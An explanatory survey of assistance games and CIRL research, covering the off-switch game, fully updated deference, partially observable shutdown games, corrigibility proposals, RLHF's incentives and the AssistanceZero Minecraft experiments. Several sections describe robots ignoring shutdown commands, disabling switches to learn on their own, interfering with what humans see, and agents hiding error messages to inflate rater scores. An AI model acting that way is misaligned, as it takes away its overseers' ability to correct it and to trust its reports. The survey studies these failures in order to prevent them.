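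Carey accepts that the off-switch theorems hold when the robot's prior and reward function are free of errors. But Carey objects that people need an off switch most when something else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on everything else being right. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design may well be possible within CIRL. The scenarios show what can go wrong but not how likely it is, because the 10% and the −50 are made up.

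### Longer games and questions that take time

A robot with a correct model can also stop deferring if the game changes slightly. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave's 2022 critique of corrigibility in CIRL showed that the main results require human feedback to be free. Garber and colleagues also cite the critique on new reasons to avoid shutdown that may arise when a game lasts several rounds.

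The paper's example shows how much the inconvenience of giving feedback can matter. If the woman never errs, a robot that is 60% sure gains 4 by waiting for her decision, so it should ask unless interrupting her loses more than 4. A robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.1, so it will act without asking even if the interruption would be a very minor annoyance. Most people would want this from an assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions a day, but the robot will do some things before anyone has a chance to object.

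A different problem arises when the robot and the human interact repeatedly. Suppose the robot can work for 100 days. On the first day it proposes a task, and the human tells it to switch off. It infers that she dislikes that task, but it thinks a second task is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 a day. If it switches off, it earns nothing more. If it does nothing that day and proposes the second task the next morning, it can expect ½ × 10 × 99 = 495, assuming she approves the task only if it is good. It therefore ignores the instruction to switch off.

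She could prevent this if she had a separate way to say "not that, but stay on". The robot could then take an instruction to switch off as evidence that none of its other tasks is worthwhile either, provided she knows what those tasks are. The failure is milder than in Carey's scenario, since the robot drops the task she rejected and asks again, but it still doesn't switch off when told to.

Feedback is useless if it can't change what the robot does, even when giving it carries no penalty. This is the case for the literal robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game.

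### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another limit of their model, which is that the human can tell the robot about the goal only by pressing the switch. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, use that source, and then decide for itself.

Suppose that in the 60% case the robot can disable the switch and study the woman's habits until it knows whether she wants the papers. If this study reduces the reward by k, the plan is worth 6 − k, while deferring to her is worth 6 − 10ε. If she errs 5% of the time, the robot will prefer to disable the switch whenever k is below 0.5.

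Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes this a general objection, the *problem of fully updated deference*. Yudkowsky argues that even if people know more than an uncertain machine about its real goal, this won't persuade it to accept shutdown, because it would do better to stay on, learn what they know, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to listen to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out the argument, with replies from Yudkowsky and Russell.

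If the robot's model of the human is right, this loss of deference does her no harm by her own standards. In the example, she gets 6 − k instead of 5.5, and the robot stops deferring only because her decision would no longer improve the result. A robot that knows what she wants and overrides her when she reaches for the switch by mistake is playing the assistance game correctly.

Yudkowsky considers the case where the model is wrong. A machine might somehow come to believe that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and be unsure only about the colour. If they try to switch it off, it can resist, find out that they like red, and make red paperclips. The machine is uncertain about its goal and learns from people, but every goal it considers is terrible. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* adds that the same reasoning applies if what the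 machine eventually learns differs from the true goal by 1% or 0.1%, though the harm might then be much smaller.

Russell objects that such a machine must have started with a prior that gives probability only to paperclip goals. With a broad prior, people's protests would count as evidence against all of those goals. He argues that the off-switch argument also applies to the option of staying on to learn more. If the machine might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it can't be sure that people would let it keep observing, so it should tell them its plan and let them decide. And if the prior leaves out the true goal but includes one that is nearly the same, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which Russell thinks is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

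Yudkowsky replies that a machine can stop listening to people before it is certain. It will stop when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, and it can foresee this and start protecting itself earlier. He doubts that any learning rule people can now state would end up close enough to human values for Russell's 99.9% to apply. He agrees that a rule for learning preferences is progress compared with writing the preferences down, but he argues that if the rule is faulty, the machine won't let anyone edit the rule.

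According to the article, the central question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. That seems right, and it explains why the two sides can agree on the theorem but disagree about its use. Russell's first reply works for any goal to which the prior gives some probability, provided that the machine also has a sound model of how people's protests relate to their goals. It doesn't help with Carey's sign error or with the coffee drinker whose cup is too small, because in those cases the robot explains away the evidence that should have corrected it. Russell's 99.9% would make such errors tolerable if they were always slight, but a small error in a reward function, such as the one wrong character in Carey's example, can lead to a large loss.

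### When neither side knows everything

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in their *partially observable off-switch game*, where the robot may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational and the two share a reward.

In one example, she wants to delete some files, and the robot has obtained a program to do it. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The program is written for one of these versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the program has the following values:

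| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits for her decision, she does best to allow the program on 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which earns (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The robot can do better by running the older program without asking and waiting only when it has the newer one. When it waits, she can infer that the program is for 2.0, and she allows it only if she has 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal policy pair, so an optimal robot acts without asking her half of the time.

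If one player knows everything the other does, that player can make the decision. The robot can always defer to a human who knows at least as much as it does, and never needs to defer to one who knows no more than it does. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two kinds of program:

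| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version, the robot should always wait, and the average is 1. If she can see the whole number, the robot should run program A at once and wait only with program B. When it waits, she can then infer that it has program B, so she refuses on 1.0. This avoids the loss of 5 and raises the average to 4/3. If the robot waited every time, she couldn't tell which program it had, and the average would be only 7/6.

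Real messages can remove the problem. In the first example, the robot could tell her which version the program is for. She would then allow it only on the right computer, and the average would be 2, higher than with either earlier policy. In general, if the robot can tell her everything it has seen, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers. But a limited increase in communication can make the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to those the robot can send changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

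These effects occur even if the human infers nothing from the robot's actions, including its waiting, and relies only on what she has seen herself. More information for her can then lower the reward, which gives the robot an incentive to interfere with what she observes.

Although the pair gets more reward here when the robot bypasses the human, Garber and colleagues note that the reward in the model may not capture everything she cares about, in which case a policy that maximizes it by avoiding shutdown may be worrying. Their results cover a single decision with feedback that carries no penalty, and they leave open how often such games arise in practice. Even so, the results weaken the hope that uncertainty alone will keep a robot open to correction, because this robot has no error in its reward function and still has a reason to act without asking.

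### Correction without uncertainty

Several recent papers try to make shutdown less dependent on what the robot believes about people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to a system that is trying to maximize the human's reward, and that building such a system is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to transform any goal so that the system accepts updates to it and neither prevents nor causes a press of the shutdown button. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also treats supervision as a game between a human and an AI, but its AI doesn't have to be uncertain about the human's preferences or learn her reward function.

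*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable off-switch game and proves that adding a small set of utilities guarantees corrigibility in that game. *The Oversight Game* calls this approach *lexicographic*, meaning that a lower-ranked utility matters only when the options tie on every higher-ranked one. If keeping the switch working ranks above the task, no amount of success at the task can justify disabling the switch. A sign error in the task's reward would then leave the switch intact, which is close to what Carey wanted. But the designer has to get the higher-ranked utilities right, and the robot has to recognise whether its switch works. The proof defines a working switch as one where the robot shuts down after waiting and receiving an "off" reply.

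Another approach keeps the assistance game but changes how the robot values shutdown. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the human's instructions include whether to shut down, and the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. The paper treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. A *non-Archimedean* utility allows one kind of value to outweigh any finite amount of another, so the robot can't make up for ignoring the command by doing more of the task. The paper requires that the robot always have a better option than blocking shutdown once the human has ordered it.

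*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether a robot should accept shutdown in every situation. It defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, which allows for cases like the toddler in the car. It also drops the usual rule that a system must not cause people to switch it off, because a robot whose actions are about to lead to a catastrophe may be right to encourage people to stop it.

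All of this matters less if trained systems are unsure of their goals and have good models of people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that they will normally have settled goals. It mentions a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that would not require uncertainty. Under this proposal, an agent would have no preference between courses of events that differ in length, so it would gain nothing by prolonging its own operation. The paper also describes a more hopeful possibility, which it attributes to Christiano. Training that rewards deference and penalizes attempts to avoid shutdown might produce a system that stays corrigible, whether or not it is uncertain about what people want.

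## Does solving the game directly do better than training on human feedback?

Developers rarely build an assistant by solving an assistance game. Most use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people judge a system's outputs and training makes it produce more of what they approve of. Emmons and colleagues note that RLHF can itself count as an algorithm for solving assistance games. It is a rough one because it splits the game into two parts and solves them separately.

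### A game cut in two

In the first half of training on human feedback, people called raters compare pairs of outputs. The developer uses their choices to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each output a score. The usual method assumes that raters are Boltzmann-rational. With β = 1, an output worth one point more than the other wins 73% of their comparisons. Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation. If raters choose A over B 88% of the time, A's score should be about two points higher. In the second half, reinforcement learning adjusts the system until its outputs score as highly as possible.

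Developers know how to carry out both halves of training on human feedback with very large models, but nobody knows how to solve the full game at that scale. However, the human is no longer a player with a task of her own, and she can't choose her actions to tell the system what it still needs to know. The system usually treats the reward model's scores as the goal, so it has no uncertainty about the goal left to resolve. The Boltzmann model also assumes that a rater's choices depend on what each output is really worth, but she can judge only what she has seen of it.

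### Making the crust first

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes what a robot loses when it finishes learning the goal before it starts to act. Shah explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot should make the crust, wait until she comes home, ask which filling to use, and then finish the pie.

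We can calculate what this plan is worth using invented numbers. Suppose the crust takes 40 minutes and the rest takes 20. The right pie is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 0, and each ten minutes Alice waits after getting home subtracts 1 point.

| Plan | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Guess the filling and have the pie ready | 3.3 |
| Ask when she gets home, then start baking | 4 |
| Make the crust, ask, then add the filling | 8 |

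A robot with separate modules for learning and acting can't form the third plan, because its acting module can't ask a question and its learning module can't make a crust.

Shah gives two further advantages of combining learning with acting. The first is that the robot can choose questions relevant to its work. A household robot built only to learn Alice's preferences might ask when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens landed, since every answer would give it some information about θ. A robot that is also planning its work can tell which of those answers it will need. The second advantage is that the robot can help while it is still learning. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a robot that learns first would have to watch her bake and help only the next time.

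The paper proves that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, one for communicating and one for acting. But Shah also distinguishes how developers train a system from what the system does afterwards, and human feedback can train a robot to behave as though it were playing the full game. If raters watched complete recordings of pie-making, for example, they would probably prefer the robot that made the crust and then asked.

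Much therefore depends on what raters compare. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to clean up a spreadsheet. The chatbot assigns a 60% probability to her wanting duplicates removed and 40% to her wanting tidier formatting. The right result is worth 10 points to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and answering a question loses her 1 point. Guessing that she wants duplicates removed earns 6 points on average, while asking first earns 9. But a rater who sees only the chatbot's next message must compare a finished job with a question, without seeing the work that would follow the user's answer. If the rater scores the question below 6, training will teach the chatbot to guess.

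*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of RLHF as developers apply it to language models, where raters compare conversations that differ only in the last message. Comparing whole conversations would remove this reason to guess, but it would not help with anything the rater can't see.

### When the rater sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with raters who see only part of what happened. A rater receives observations o, such as a log file, and has a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s behind them. A reward model fitted to her choices will then learn her estimate of the reward:

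estimated reward = Σₛ B(s | o) × R(s).

In one of the paper's examples, an agent can install software and discard a command's error messages. If the log ends with a driver's successful installation, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried something else, failed and hidden the error. The paper assumes that the rater considers only explanations that could have produced the log, so she can go wrong only by misjudging how likely each one is.

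The rewards in the following version are invented. The driver alone is worth 1, and the driver with another program is worth 3. An attempt to install the other program succeeds half the time, and a failed attempt damages the machine, for a total reward of −3. Let p be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when she sees the driver succeed and then sees nothing more.

| What the agent does | True average | Rater's average score if p = 0.1 | Rater's average score if p = 0.9 |
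|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | 0.6 | −2.6 |
| Tries the program with errors visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries the program with errors hidden | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The agent should stop after the driver, but training on these scores teaches it to try the program and hide any errors. This is *deceptive inflating*, in which the agent makes its work look better than it is. A more suspicious rater doesn't solve the problem here, because she also suspects an agent that honestly stopped. Stopping scores 1 − 4p and hiding errors scores 2 − 2p, which is higher for every value of p.

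The other failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some real reward to convince the rater that its work is good. Suppose the agent has installed everything correctly, which is worth 3, but the log is blank. If the rater thinks there is a 40% chance that it hid a failure worth −3, she scores the work at 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. Writing a long report would convince her but waste an hour of her time, which lowers the real reward to 2. The agent learns to write the report because it raises her score from 0.6 to 2, even though she would have been better off without it.

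If training used the true reward instead, the agent would stop after the driver in the first case and leave out the report in the second. In an assistance game, both players receive the true reward by definition. In practice, a developer can train on that reward only by finding some way to calculate it.

Experiments have also found this kind of behaviour in language models. Emmons and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, as evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches models to mislead people. The models tested are now old, so the studies are better evidence of what the training method can do than of how today's assistants behave.

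### Asking for the rating later

One possible fix is to ask for the rating after the person has seen the consequences. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that approval of individual outputs tends to neglect their later effects. If the rater in the installation example scored the agent after trying to use the machine, a hidden failure would get −3 and stopping would get 1, so training would favour stopping.

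Real consequences can take months to appear. A developer could instead simulate them and let the rater judge with this *hindsight* before anyone is affected. The simulation's accuracy would then limit the rating's accuracy. If the simulation omits the damage that the installation did to the machine, the rater won't find out about it.

Hindsight can correct mistakes about facts, but it protects less against a system that changes what people want. In the earlier example by Carroll and colleagues, Bob approved of becoming a conspiracy theorist once he had become one, so asking him later would make the rating worse.

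### Building a house from an unseen blueprint

Researchers had difficulty testing whether solving the game works better in practice while the games they could solve were tiny. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. In their own game, set in a version of Minecraft, a human and an assistant build a house together, and only the human can see the blueprint.

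The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds air or one of nine other types of block. Either player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. There are more than 20,000 possible actions across all block types and locations, although most are unavailable at any given moment. The reward parameter θ is the blueprint. The pair gains 1 point for each block placed or broken correctly and loses 1 point for each mistake.

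There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, far too many for the methods described earlier, which list a value or a human action for every θ. But the houses are fairly predictable, which makes the task easier. They come from a collection that people built for an earlier study, so they tend to have features such as walls and roofs, and a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest. Some parts of the task also need hardly any knowledge of the blueprint, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on houses it had not seen in training.

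They fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to be a best response to it, rather than looking for the optimal policy pair. As with other fixed models, the human in their formal definition can't respond to what the assistant believes. She can correct a misunderstanding only if it has a visible effect, such as a block in the wrong place. Misunderstandings in this task usually do have visible effects, and the simulated humans in the experiments also consider past events, so this limitation probably matters less than it would in a conversation.

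### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the assistant's behaviour according to the rewards that follow, without learning to predict the blueprint or the human's actions. The assistant built almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to avoid placing any. The shared reward also rose and fell with the human's actions, which made it hard to isolate the assistant's contribution.

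One change, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing a block so that it can place the block itself. The best PPO assistant used this reward plus an extra incentive to place correct blocks.

The results below come from 1,000 games with a simulated human trained to imitate people. The human can only place and break blocks.

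| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

### Predicting first, then planning

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. A chess program knows what position each move will lead to and who has won at the end. The building assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor which blocks are correct, so its network has to predict both. The network reads the history h of the game so far and has four outputs:

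- a probability for each action that the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a probability for each type of block at each location in the blueprint
- a probability for each action that the human might take next

The third output replaces the robot's exact belief with separate probabilities for each cell, so the network doesn't have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints.

Before acting, the assistant runs many short simulations, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. At each step of a simulation, it picks the action a that maximises

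Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)).

Q(h, a) is the average value of action a in the simulations so far, π(a | h) is its probability from the network's first output, and N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. N(h) is the total number of tries from this point, and c sets how much the search explores. The search therefore favors actions that have done well so far and actions that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried.

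The search then draws a human action from the fourth output, updates the simulated world and estimates the reward. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. There it uses the network's estimate of future reward and passes the result back to the earlier steps. When the assistant actually acts, it favours the actions the search tried most often.

Suppose the network predicts that an empty cell will be brick with probability 0.7, wood with probability 0.2 and air with probability 0.1. Placing brick gains 1 point if the blueprint has brick there and loses 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If removing a block would take another action, placing it now is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. But the search can also find that waiting is better, because the human's next action may show which block belongs there.

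AssistanceZero scores the assistant's actions using the prediction from before each action, but it scores the human's actions using the prediction from after she has acted. She knows the blueprint, so if she places wood in that cell, her choice is strong evidence that wood belongs there. Under the earlier prediction, her action would be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, as though she had probably made a mistake.

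The blueprint is available during training, so it can be used to correct the network's predictions. Training also adjusts the first output to match the search's choices, and the second to match the rewards that followed. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25% in a smaller test, though the margins of error were wide. An assistant with no memory of earlier actions contributed nothing.

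The finished assistant did just as well with the search turned off. The search seems to matter mainly for training the network, which by the end has learned to choose good actions without it.

### The simulated human

An assistant trained with an unrealistic model of the human may be useless to a real person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, one with AlphaZero and one with a version of PPO that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three learned to imitate people from 18 recorded games by five players. In half of these games, an experienced player acted as the assistant. The last three combined imitation with planning, using piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those a person would be likely to take.

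The table compares four of these models with real people. *Cross-entropy* measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

| Model of the human | Cross-entropy | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, trained on all 18 games | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning, trained on all 18 games | 1.98 | 75% |
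| Real people | – | 80% |

The first two models built far too quickly and predicted people badly. Imitation alone predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse and brought the speed close to that of real people. Laidlaw and colleagues had to choose how to weight reward against imitation. More weight on reward made the model build faster than people early on, while favoring imitation made it slower throughout.

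They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst overall, and those trained with imitation and planning combined did best. This is direct evidence against training a building assistant on the standard assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational. The results also show that a model can predict single actions well and still produce a poor assistant.

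### A comparison without RLHF

For the final comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two other assistants using methods modeled on language model training. The first, which they compare to the coding tool GitHub Copilot, learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed. It acted only when confident about what the human would do. The second started from the first and learned to imitate the expert who had played the assistant in the recorded games. This corresponds to *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage before RLHF.

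| Training method | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicting the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had some advantage in these games because they used the best human model, which it had also trained with. The rivals also had much less to learn from, since only nine recorded games showed an expert assistant, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation with an exact score for every block. Trying 540 combinations of settings for the fine-tuned assistant couldn't make up for that.

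The experiment included no assistant trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues say that RLHF usually has no second player, and that raters would struggle to compare single actions, such as stepping left and stepping up, since more than half of the assistant's actions are movements. They add that fine-tuning alone can often bring a language model close to the performance of RLHF. But raters could have compared longer stretches of building. Without a test of RLHF based on such comparisons, the results don't establish that solving the game beats training on human feedback.

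### Sixteen people and their houses

In a later study, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The experimenters randomised and balanced the order of the conditions so that practice wouldn't favour any one of them, and told participants nothing about the assistants.

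Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The study is small, but it is important evidence because the assistant had not trained with these people and they had not learned to play with it.

Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. When it built a wall too high and the human broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often broke the rest itself. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. The assistant had learned what a correction usually indicates about θ. This shows that an assistant can stay open to correction during a task, at least when its model covers the person's goal. The study did not test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off.

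### Better help is not evidence of honesty

Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's success depends on the true reward, not on anyone's approval. Their experiments don't test this claim. Both players see the whole grid and can tell who last changed each block, so the assistant has no failures it could hide, and no rater decides its reward.

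The protection also comes from the reward rather than the algorithm. During training, the computer compares every block with the blueprint, so fooling the simulated human would not increase the reward. The standard PPO assistant received the same reward and so also had nothing to gain from fooling the human, yet it hardly helped at all. If a rater's approval replaced the blueprint, AssistanceZero would search for ways to win approval, and better planning could make it better at finding misleading ones.

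Emmons and colleagues showed that an assistant with exactly the human's goal may still limit what she sees, for example to tell her something it can't communicate any other way. The claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception is therefore too strong, although they do remove the simple incentive to look successful while failing.

A direct test of the advantage that Laidlaw and colleagues describe could add rooms that the human can't inspect. One assistant would train on ratings from someone who sees only the outside of the house, and another would train on the full blueprint. If the first neglected the hidden rooms and the second built them properly, that would be evidence for the advantage. The test wouldn't show how to get the equivalent of a blueprint for an ordinary request.

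### From blocks to messages

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method could replace RLHF for language models. The human's and the assistant's messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. θ would be a written description of a task, which the human could see but the assistant could not. One language model would play the human, and another would read the task description at the end and judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

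Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. Emmons and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks solving an assistance game in a simpler setting developed ways to seek information and answer questions.

The judge would be harder to fool than a user who can't check the result, but its score would not be the true reward. In the installation example, a judge given only the log would face the same ambiguity as the human rater, even with an exact description of what the user wanted. To resolve it, the judge would have to inspect the machine. For programming tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using tests that the human can't see, so that the assistant is rewarded for fixing bugs she hasn't noticed. This is an improvement where good tests exist, but it gives the assistant no reason to fix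 bugs that the tests also miss.

The simulated human is the other weak point. A language model that knows the task description may explain itself more clearly and patiently than most users do, so an assistant trained with it could come to rely on explanations that real people never give. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the simulated user on real conversations as an option. This should help, but in the building game, good predictions of the next action weren't enough.

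Other researchers are trying to avoid inferring the hidden reward. Shallow Review's list of recent research, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, includes *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Work on the game itself has also continued in 2026, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms are theoretical, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested theirs on four blocks.

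## Can better models of people remove these failures?

Many of the failures described above begin when the robot misreads the person it is helping, so an obvious remedy is a better model of people. This is difficult because the robot must infer both what the person wants and how her wants lead to her actions from the same behaviour.

### The same habits, opposite wishes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a *planner* as whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including her skills, habits and mistakes. An explanation of her behaviour pairs a planner p with a reward function R, and it fits if p(R) is exactly her policy.

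Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning and evening. Her friends would say she likes coffee in the morning but would be happier with tea in the evening, and makes evening coffee out of habit. The first row of this table describes their view, and the other rows adapt Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions to her case.

| Reward function | Planner | What the robot should serve |
|---|---|---|
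| 1 for morning coffee and for evening tea, otherwise 0 | Picks the best drink in the morning and repeats it in the evening | Coffee, then tea |
| 1 for whatever she does, otherwise 0 | Always picks the best drink | Coffee, then coffee |
| −1 for whatever she does, otherwise 0 | Always picks the worst drink | Tea, then tea |
| 0 for everything | Picks coffee whatever the reward | Anything |
| The first row with its signs reversed | Reverses the signs again, then acts as in the first row | Tea, then coffee |

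All five explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but every possible combination of drinks is best under at least one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy, as in the fourth row. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the robot knows what she would do in every situation.

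Choosing the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it, does not rule out the second, third and fourth rows. Adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward function turns any explanation into a program for her policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. These three rows need only that shortest program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

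The friends' explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though only as a conjecture, that this would take a lot of extra information for a real person. The last row doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing the signs adds almost nothing to a program, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its exact opposite.

Solving this problem requires an assumption about people that doesn't come from observing them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. The Boltzmann model already contains one, that β is positive. In a single choice, someone with β = 1 who likes tea behaves exactly like someone with β = −1 who dislikes it equally, because the probabilities depend only on β times the value. The assumption rules out the second person. But the model also treats all mistakes as random, so using it to infer preferences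 can turn a regular habit into a supposed preference.

Another possible assumption concerns a person's internal reasoning. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is playing as though his is even stronger. She may call because she wants his money and the odds suggest she will win, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and his confidence suggests she will lose. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. An observer could tell which one she has by seeing whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the observer knew what each part of her reasoning stood for.

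### Better predictions, worse inferences

A designer could compare models of people by how well they predict behaviour. Milli and Dragan use nine observations to show that the model that does better on this test can be worse at inferring goals. In kitchen terms, the two models give these probabilities for a woman's first action:

| | Fills the kettle | Fetches a cup | Opens the coffee tin |
|---|---|---|---|
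| Wants tea, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wants coffee, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wants coffee, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

On three tea mornings, she fills the kettle twice and fetches a cup once. On six coffee mornings, she fetches a cup twice and opens the tin four times. Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly and gives the nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, which is four times their probability under model 2.

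Now suppose the robot sees only the actions and starts each morning with even odds on tea. The kettle and the tin reveal her goal under both models, so only the three mornings with a cup matter. Under model 1, a cup leaves the odds even, and the probability the robot gives to the three true goals is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, a cup makes coffee two thirds likely, so the probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. (The paper prints this last figure as (1/3)(2/3)³, which would reverse the result, but its own data give 4/27.)

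Model 2 scores higher because two errors partly cancel. Coffee mornings were twice as common as the robot assumed, and model 2 wrongly treats a cup as a sign of coffee. If the robot starts with the correct odds of two to one for coffee, model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 scores only 16/125 (0.128). So correcting one part of the robot's model can make its inferences worse if another part is still wrong.

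A model can also predict people better without inferring their goals better, because much of what people do has nothing to do with their goals. Knowing which hand a person uses to lift a cup helps a model predict her movements, but not infer what she wants to drink. In the building game, too, the human model that predicted single actions best did not produce the best assistant. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for accurate inference, but this is harder to compute because each adjustment has to take every possible goal into account.

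### How far a small error can spread

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's true policy, which is zero when the two are identical. They first prove that in tasks with continuous actions, for any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes but whose true θ is far from the robot's estimate. The squared error in θ is more than half of the largest possible.

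For example, suppose the robot watches a woman measure out 18.3 grams of coffee. The robot's model describes her perfectly except in a tiny range around that amount. The true probability that she lands in this range is 0.1%, a million times what the model predicts for someone with her θ. The divergence is only about 0.013, because the range is so small. But she did land in it, so the robot treats her true θ as a million times less likely than it should.

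Hong and colleagues' proof similarly alters the human's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, and they consider this unlikely to happen in practice. They also prove a more encouraging result. If the true policy and the model both meet a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, with constant c, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Halving the divergence then halves the upper limit on the squared error. Roughly, the condition means that once a higher reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising that reward further never makes her switch back. The coffee example and a simple navigation problem in the paper both violate this condition. In simulations with several human biases, and with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model of the human did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

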